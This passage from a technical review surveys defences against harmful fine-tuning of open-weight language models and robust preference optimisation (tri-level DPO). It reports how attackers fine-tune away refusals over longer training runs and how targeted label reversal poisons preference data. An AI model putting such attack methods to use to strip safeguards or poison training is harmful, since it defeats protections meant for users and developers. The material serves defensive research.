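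Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, using the default settings from the original papers. On the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen3 models, Booster and three other defences left the average score over malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. A variant of Vaccine lowered the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10 per cent, but harmfulness after an attack was still at least 0.70.

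The defences helped against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 updates on data that was 2 per cent harmful. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, Booster lowered the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. A version of TAR lowered the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, the score was still 0.82 or above with every defence, tuned or untuned.

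### When the attacker keeps training

Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They applied six defences to each of four open models, then ran the same harmful training for three passes through the data at three learning rates. At 21 checkpoints in each run, they measured harmfulness, on the same 0-to-1 scale, and accuracy on general questions.

In all 72 runs with a defence, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. Harmfulness usually rose within the first pass, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so many of the defences did little to delay the increase.

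"More harmful than at release" is a weak test of failure, since the smallest increase was only 0.022. One defence, VAA, trains refusals under weight perturbations and concentrates on the safety examples the model currently handles worst. It succeeded on the Zephyr model, keeping the score at or below 0.069 throughout, but the defended model's accuracy on general questions at release was 42.5 per cent, compared with 66.4 for the undefended model. On Qwen3, the score with VAA ended at 0.241, but accuracy had fallen to 25.5 per cent, which is close to guessing on questions with four options, so an attacker would have gained little from that model.

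Other defences let the attacker keep a useful model. With Vaccine on Llama 2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest learning rate, while general accuracy increased. CTRAP is meant to make harmful training destroy a model's abilities, but on Zephyr accuracy fell only from 57.4 to 50.1 per cent, and harmfulness ended at 0.521.

Each run used a single random seed and the same attack data, and trained for only three passes. VAA's success on Zephyr might not hold under a longer attack. The short training matters less for the other results, because more training would give the attacker more chances.

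### Why no fixed radius is enough

Suppose a defence keeps a model safe under every change to its weights of length up to $R$, and each attack update moves the weights by $s$ in a roughly constant direction. The attacker leaves the protected region after about $R/s$ updates. Doubling $R$, as the flatter loss did in the ShaPO calculation, doubles that number but gives no protection outside the region. A harmful loss with a small gradient can slow the attacker, but common optimisers rescale their steps, so the steps may still be large.

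The attacker has an advantage because, as Zloczower and colleagues stress, the developer has to finalise the defence before release, and the attacker then chooses how long to train. All fifteen defences they reviewed are designed around something finite, such as a bounded shift, a short simulated attack, or a link between harmful and ordinary behaviour that exists at release. Nothing maintains the protection once someone else is updating the weights.

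Simulating a longer attack raises the number of attack updates a model can withstand, but it takes much more compute. If a developer simulated a new 3,000-update attack for each of 15,000 defence updates, the simulations would take 45 million updates. Using each simulated attack 1,000 times, as PATCHER does, would reduce this to 45,000. An attacker could still exceed the simulated length by training for 4,000 updates.

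The theory behind PATCHER contains the same limit. It bounds the relative error in the gradient that the defence trains on, compared with the gradient it would need against the real attack, by

$$\eta\,\big[ M_h\, T_{\text{attack}} + M_s\, G\, (T_{\text{attack}} - T_{\text{sim}}) \big] + O(\eta^2).$$

The real attack has $T_{\text{attack}}$ updates and the simulation has $T_{\text{sim}} \le T_{\text{attack}}$. The learning rate is $\eta$, the constants $M_h$ and $M_s$ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses change, and $G$ limits the ratio between those gradients. A longer simulation shrinks the second term. The first term grows with the length of the real attack, even if the simulation is just as long, and the defence is no longer guaranteed to improve once the relative error exceeds 1. The theorem also assumes that the simulated and real attacks use the same data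 and learning rate.

An attacker with no limit on training could overwrite every weight. The worst case would then be the same whatever the developer had released, leaving nothing to optimise in the min-max problem. A claim of tamper resistance therefore needs to state how much training the attacker is allowed, and a test needs to continue past that limit. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring harmfulness and general ability throughout the attack and running the same attack on an undefended copy of the model.

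### Raising the cost

Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. In their view, practical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. This falls short of durable protection, but it can still be worthwhile. Some people have little computing power, skill or harmful data, and others weaken a model's refusals by accident through ordinary fine-tuning. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can also limit how long its customers train and check what they upload. The gains in TamperBench against the weaker attack are most relevant to such cases.

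The argument is incomplete for openly released weights, because only the first successful attacker has to put in the effort of altering the model. That person can publish the altered model for everyone else, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Altering the model also has to take more effort than the attacker's alternatives, which include using a similarly capable model with no such defence.

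Present defences seem to increase models' resistance to harmful updates only modestly. Hossain and colleagues cite Casper and colleagues' observation that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful updates, while the best result in other researchers' tests is several hundred.

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the original training data. If a model has never learned how to do something dangerous, removing its refusals does not supply the knowledge, so an attacker also needs suitable data to teach it. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological hazards, in one case using computation equal to less than 1 per cent of that used for training, though that filter also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering appears to work best for whole technical fields. It has done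 little to instil general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, and one attempt on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss was ineffective. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so it is unclear how much developers could remove without making the model less useful for defence.

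## Defending against several threats at once

Developers can protect a model against several threats by giving each one its own uncertainty set and training against the worst case in all of them. Jian and Yang's tri-level DPO does this for preference data, with separate radii for the mix of groups in the data, the prompts and the labels.

### A radius for each threat

Let $\alpha_g$ be group $g$'s share of the training data. The uncertainty set of tri-level DPO allows three kinds of change:

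- The group weights $\omega$ may move up to a total variation distance of $\rho_G$ from the shares $\alpha$.
- Each group's distribution of prompts may move up to a Wasserstein distance of $\rho_X$.
- On each comparison, the recorded label may be reversed with a probability $\varepsilon$ of up to $\rho_S$.

The set is rectangular because a change of one kind leaves the allowance for the others untouched. The worst cases can therefore be nested:

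$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\omega} \sum_g \omega_g \; \max_{Q_g} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q_g}\Big[ \max_{0 \le \varepsilon \le \rho_S} \big\{ (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) \big\} \Big].$$

Here $Q_g$ is the shifted distribution of prompts for group $g$, and $\ell(m)$ is the DPO loss at margin $m$. The most damaging label error on a comparison doesn't depend on the group weights, so the algorithm can start with the innermost problem and solve for the labels, then the prompts, then the group weights. If the three kinds of change shared one budget, reversing more labels would leave less budget for shifting the prompts, and the algorithm would have to solve all three problems together.

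Suppose two groups make up 70 and 30 per cent of the data, and the model has a margin of 2 on the larger group's comparisons and 1 on the smaller group's. Up to 5 per cent of the labels may be wrong, changing the prompt can lower any margin by 0.5, and a tenth of the total weight can move between the groups.

| Worst case over | Loss, larger group | Loss, smaller group | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
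| Nothing | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Labels | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Labels and prompts | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Labels, prompts and group weights | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

### The label term

Since $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the expression in braces equals $\ell(m) + \varepsilon m$. If the margin is positive, the worst choice of $\varepsilon$ is the largest one, $\rho_S$. If it is negative, reversing the label would help the model, so the worst choice is zero. The robust loss is therefore

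$$\ell(m) + \rho_S \max(m, 0).$$

For positive margins, this is exactly the label smoothing of conservative DPO with $\rho_S$ in place of the flip rate, so the best margin is again $\log((1-\rho_S)/\rho_S)$. The best margin is $\log 19$, or about 2.94, at a radius of $\rho_S = 0.05$, and zero at any radius of 0.5 or more.

The two losses differ when the model disagrees with the recorded label. Smoothing slightly weakens the push towards that label, while tri-level DPO pushes as hard as plain DPO. At a margin of −3 and a radius of 0.05, the weight is 0.90 under smoothing and 0.95 under tri-level DPO. Tri-level DPO's label term therefore limits confidence in labels the model has already learned, but does not discount labels the model contradicts.

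### The training loop

One update has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of comparisons from every group.
2. For each comparison, start from the original prompt embedding and take one or more gradient steps to find a perturbation $\delta$ that raises the label-robust loss minus a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2$. Keep $\|\delta\|^2$ at or below $2\rho_X$, and leave the responses unchanged.
3. Average the penalised losses within each group. Multiply each group's weight by the exponential of its average loss times a step size, then bring the weights back to within $\rho_G$ of the training shares.
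4. Hold the perturbations and weights fixed, and take a gradient step that lowers the weighted loss.

The label problem needs no search because the loss already includes its solution. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the group weights added about 3.5 minutes to plain DPO's training time, the prompt search added a further 10.3 minutes, and the label term added about 1.1 minutes.

The threats can interact when a group has many wrong labels, because its loss is high and step 3 gives it more weight. In the group method of Ramesh and colleagues, the smallest group can end up with all the weight. The group radius limits this. With a radius of 0.2, a group that supplies 3 per cent of the data can get at most 23 per cent of the weight.

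The label and prompt terms also interact. The robust loss is lowest at a margin of 2.94. Above that value, the loss increases with the margin, so the prompt search looks for a prompt on which the model is even more confident.

In the main experiments, step 2 takes only one gradient step, with a step size of 0.001. The values of $\rho_X$ tried ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01, which limit the perturbation's length to at most 0.014 for the smallest value and 0.14 for the largest. One step reaches the smaller limit only if the gradient is longer than 14, and the larger limit only if it is longer than 141. When the step falls short of the limit, a larger radius only adds a constant to the loss. This may be why Jian and Yang found that performance rose with the prompt radius at first and then levelled off.

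They also prove that the learned weights approach the ones that unlimited data would give, at a rate of $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. If that group supplies 300 of 10,000 comparisons, the bound is about 2.4 times what it would be for a group of 10,000. The proof assumes a log-linear policy and a fixed penalty $\gamma$. It bounds only estimation error, so it does not show that the model will do well after a shift.

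### Does each set work best against its own threat?

Jian and Yang built their main test from short social media posts labelled with emotions. The first four tokens of a post serve as the prompt, and a reward model scores eight completions for fear and anger. The completions with the highest and lowest scores form a comparison. In training, fear counts for 80 per cent of the score and anger for 20. A clustering algorithm divides the examples into six groups, each containing between 3 and 40 per cent of the training data.

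The group shift makes the six groups equally common. The prompt shift replaces at most one word in each prompt with a synonym, and the preference shift swaps the weights on fear and anger. A combined test applies all three shifts. The table gives Qwen2.5-0.5B's worst-group accuracy, which is the percentage of pairs it ranks correctly in the group where it does worst. Each figure is the average of three training runs. Wasserstein DPO is the transport version from Xu and colleagues. Each single-threat version of tri-level DPO switches off the sets for the other two threats.

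| Method | No shift | Groups | Prompts | Preferences | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Dr.DPO | 81.4 | 77.1 | 76.8 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| Wasserstein DPO | 84.1 | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| Tri-level, groups only | 77.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| Tri-level, prompts only | 83.8 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| Tri-level, labels only | 78.3 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
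| Tri-level, all three | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 79.9 |

Under the group shift, the prompt-only version reached 80.4 per cent and the group-only version 76.8. The prompt-only version also beat the label-only version when preferences changed. It was the best single-threat version in every column, including the one without a shift, so its advantage probably comes from better training in general. The three versions had nearly the same average accuracy under the group shift, between 82.8 and 83.0 per cent.

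The full method scored best in every column but one. Under the combined shift, where using three sets should help most, it beat the prompt-only version by only 0.3 points in the worst group and 0.9 on average. Most of its advantage over plain DPO under that shift came from the prompt perturbations.

Differences of a few points in this table need caution. Worst-group accuracy should be about the same in the first two columns, because making the groups equally common doesn't change the examples within any group. But for Wasserstein DPO it falls from 84.1 to 78.9. Much of that gap probably comes from which examples happened to be in the test set, and the spread between training runs doesn't measure this kind of error. However, all the methods were tested on the same examples, and the prompt-only version scored higher than the group-only version on both sets.

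The pattern was different on Llama-3.2-1B. The group-only version scored 83.4 per cent in the worst group under the group shift, the same as plain DPO, and the prompt-only and label-only versions scored lower. Across ten measures, plain DPO had an average rank of 4.2 among seven methods, Wasserstein DPO averaged 5.8, and Dr.DPO ranked last every time. Wasserstein DPO and Dr.DPO were designed for robustness but ranked below plain DPO here, although Wasserstein DPO had been clearly better than plain DPO on Qwen.

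Comparing these results with those on the unshifted test helps separate robustness from better training. The table shows how many percentage points tri-level DPO added to plain DPO's average accuracy.

| Model | Gain without a shift | Average gain under the four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 5.2 |

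Most of tri-level DPO's gain on the Qwen models appeared only when the data shifted. It helped the Llama models at least as much without a shift as with one, so there is little sign that it made them more robust.

At least two of the test shifts also lie outside the sets used in training, so the worst-case guarantee does not apply to them. Making the groups equally common moves their shares by a total variation distance of 0.32, but the largest group radius that Jian and Yang tried was 0.2. If swapping fear and anger reverses the preferred response on some comparison, covering that change would take a label radius of 1, and the largest they tried was also 0.2. The preference shift was mild in practice, since it lowered plain DPO's average accuracy by only 4 points on Qwen and 2 on the smaller Llama.

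The main comparisons use models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, one emotion dataset and artificial shifts. Clustering produced the groups, and a model scored the completions, so the results provide little evidence about how real populations disagree.

A test of general abilities after training on UltraFeedback included larger models. On an 8-billion-parameter model, tri-level DPO raised accuracy on following explicit instructions from 75.4 to 79.6 per cent, and about half of that gain was present with the label radius set to zero. Scores on the other five benchmarks changed by at most 1.4 points. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, Dr.DPO had the best average over the six benchmarks, at 28.95 per cent compared with 28.77 for tri-level DPO and 28.30 for plain DPO, although it had come last in the emotion tests on the same base model.

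### Random and targeted poisoning

Jian and Yang also reversed between 10 and 40 per cent of the training labels and tested the resulting Llama-3.2-1B models on clean comparisons. When they chose the labels to reverse at random, robust DPO, the debiased loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, did best. Tri-level DPO generally beat plain DPO and was close to Dr.DPO.

In a second attack, they reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest difference in reward, where the better response is most obvious. Dr.DPO did well at low poisoning rates, but tri-level DPO beat every other method at high ones. Robust DPO assumes that labels are flipped at random and pushes the model harder towards the recorded labels, which is harmful when an attacker has chosen the clearest comparisons. Dr.DPO may fail for the same reason as it did when labels were reversed by length, once the false pattern is common enough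 for the model to learn. A limit on the margin restrains the model whichever labels are wrong.

These tests ran with the group and prompt sets switched off, so they compare a one-sided form of label smoothing with other label corrections and are not evidence for combining sets. The baselines did not include conservative DPO, which smooths labels on both sides, so it is unclear whether the one-sided form matters. The results fit the idea that a method works best on the errors it assumes, at least for robust DPO and random flips.

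### The price of independent worst cases

A rectangular set allows every part to go wrong at once. In the example of the two groups, the average loss with all three changes is 0.37. If only two of the changes could happen together, the worst average would be 0.34, and if only one could happen, it would be 0.28, from the change of prompts. A developer who trains against all three together when they never coincide gives up performance unnecessarily. DPO-PRO's lower win rates on UltraFeedback without added noise suggest that even a single unneeded set can reduce performance.

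The excess grows quickly with the number of parts. Suppose that each of $n$ independent changes can raise the loss by up to 1. Over a rectangular set, the worst total rise is $n$. If the changes share a budget, with the sum of their squares at most 1, the worst total is $\sqrt{n}$. The shared budget lowers the worst total from 3 to about 1.7 for three threats, and from 10,000 to 100 for 10,000 prompts that each have their own uncertainty.

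Most of the theory of such sets comes from robust Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between states, and its action in each state determines the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The robust version puts an uncertainty set around those probabilities. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares a rectangular set to a cube and a coupled set to the ball inside it. The corners of the cube represent large errors in every state at once, which are very unlikely. The ball fills about half of the cube in three dimensions but only about 0.25 per cent in ten, so almost all of a rectangular set with many dimensions consists of cases that the coupled set leaves out.

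Rectangular sets remain popular because they make robust problems much easier to solve. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that they let the adversary minimise the value of each state separately, so standard step-by-step algorithms still work. It also proves that coupling can make even evaluating one fixed policy NP-hard. In its example, a single unknown distribution determines the next state wherever the agent is, and the reward depends on where the agent lands. Robust Nash Alignment, which couples the preferences between all the responses to a prompt, has to solve an approximate game for similar reasons.

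Some coupled sets avoid the difficulty. Kumar and colleagues point out that the general hardness proof needs a set with many flat sides, so it does not cover a ball defined by one limit on the total error. They show that such a ball is a union of infinitely many rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget between the parts:

$$\min_{P \in \text{ball}} J(P) = \min_{b \,:\, \|b\| \le \rho} \;\; \min_{P \in \text{rectangle}(b)} J(P),$$

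where $J$ is the agent's return and $b$ lists how much of the budget each part receives. A similar search would be manageable for the three levels of tri-level DPO. There are 66 ways to divide ten units of budget between groups, prompts and labels, and each division gives a problem that the nested method can solve. Dividing a budget among thousands of separate comparisons in this way would be hopeless.

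A defense can also assume that only a limited number of parts will go wrong. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) introduced this idea for decision processes. Any state's parameters may take their worst values, but only a fixed number of states may deviate. In one version, the limit applies along the agent's path. According to Grand-Clément, solving that version with a limit of $k$ deviations takes $k+1$ copies of every state, to record how many deviations have happened. It also assumes that the agent can tell when a deviation has occurred, which may be unrealistic for an agent that sees only the resulting states. The calculation is simpler for three threats to a language model. A developer who expects at most one of them can compute the worst-case loss for each and train on the largest.

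Coupling does not always make a policy less cautious. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) finds that all the known non-rectangular sets that step-by-step algorithms can handle are equivalent to rectangular ones. In these sets, coupling removes unlikely cases but leaves the worst-case value of every policy unchanged. A set that does reduce caution seems to need a different and usually harder algorithm.

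### Choosing the radius

Each additional set needs a radius, and a poor choice can cancel the benefit. Ahmed and colleagues suggest deriving the radius from the amount of data, using concentration inequalities, which bound how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. The set then contains every preference that the data leave plausible. For example, if 100 randomly chosen people vote on a pair of responses, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true share of support within 0.14 of the observed share with 95 per cent confidence. With 10,000 votes, the bound falls to 0.014. With one vote, which is all that most comparisons get, the bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't rule out any level of support.

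Combining sets makes these radii larger. If three sets each contain the truth with 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all three do is only 85 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent requires about 98.3 per cent confidence for each set.

A concentration bound covers errors from having too few samples of one population. It shrinks to zero as the data grow, even if the model's future users will be quite different from that population. A radius meant to cover such a shift therefore has to be based on evidence about shifts.

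Held-out shifts can provide evidence for choosing the radius. A developer could hold out one country, period or source of prompts, train on the rest with several radii, and choose the radius that performs best on the held-out data. For group weights, the developer can measure the distance directly by comparing each group's share in past years. The method depends on past shifts resembling future ones. It also needs a second held-out shift for the final test, because the score on the shift used for tuning will be too favourable.

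Tuning on the same shift used for testing gives the best test results, but those results are the least informative about deployment. For example, these are the robust policy's win rates for each training radius and judge in the summary-writing test by Ahmed and colleagues.

| Radius | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% | 65.7% |
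| Better radius for each judge | 70.8% | 61.5% | 73.2% | 68.5% |

Choosing the radius after seeing each judge's verdict adds almost three points over the better fixed radius. The advantage could be larger with more radii or more judges.

Jian and Yang avoided this problem by tuning on data without a shift. That keeps the test fair, but they couldn't learn from such data how large a shift to prepare for. The procedure selects whichever radius helps ordinary training most, which may explain why part of the gain appeared without a shift. Tri-level DPO also has more settings to tune than plain DPO, with 640 combinations in its full grid of candidate values, so a fair comparison has to give every method a similar number of tuning attempts.

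The best training radius need not match the size of the shift. In the film review experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, policies trained at radii from 0.01 to 0.15 were tested on populations at distances of up to 0.05. The share of populations that preferred the robust policy fell from 98.6 to 93.4 per cent as the training radius grew. The policy trained at the smallest radius also did well on populations far outside that radius. In their artificial games, however, keeping the training radius close to the test radius usually mattered.

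### What a fair test of transfer would measure

To test whether protection against one threat carries over to others, researchers could train one model for each threat and expose every model to every threat. The results form a grid, with training threats as rows and test threats as columns. If protection is specific to the training threat, the highest scores lie on the diagonal. If one row is best in every column, as with the prompt-only version on Qwen, the method may simply be a better way to train. The grid must include a column with no threat to distinguish protection from better training overall.

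The useful measure for each cell is specific protection, which is a method's gain over plain DPO under the threat minus its gain without the threat. Tri-level DPO provided about 2.9 points of specific protection on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and none on the Llama model of the same size. The comparison should also include plain DPO with a tuned $\beta$ and stopping time.

The threats also need to be comparable in strength. If a synonym swap lowers plain DPO's score by one point and a poisoning attack lowers it by twenty, a defense has much less room to improve on the first than on the second. One remedy is to adjust each threat until it lowers plain DPO's score by a similar amount, then test at several strengths, including some beyond the training radius.

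A combined method would need its own row in the grid, next to single-threat methods given the same computation and number of tuning attempts. When Yang and colleagues added ShaPO to several methods for noisy or shifted data, win rates rose in every combination, but an overall win rate cannot show which threat ShaPO stopped. A full grid would add mistaken rewards, hostile prompts and altered weights, none of which the experiments on tri-level DPO include. For hostile prompts and altered weights, the tester would have to search for new attacks against each finished model, since an attack fitted to a plain DPO model might fail against another model for that reason alone. The tester would also have to count refusals of harmless requests.
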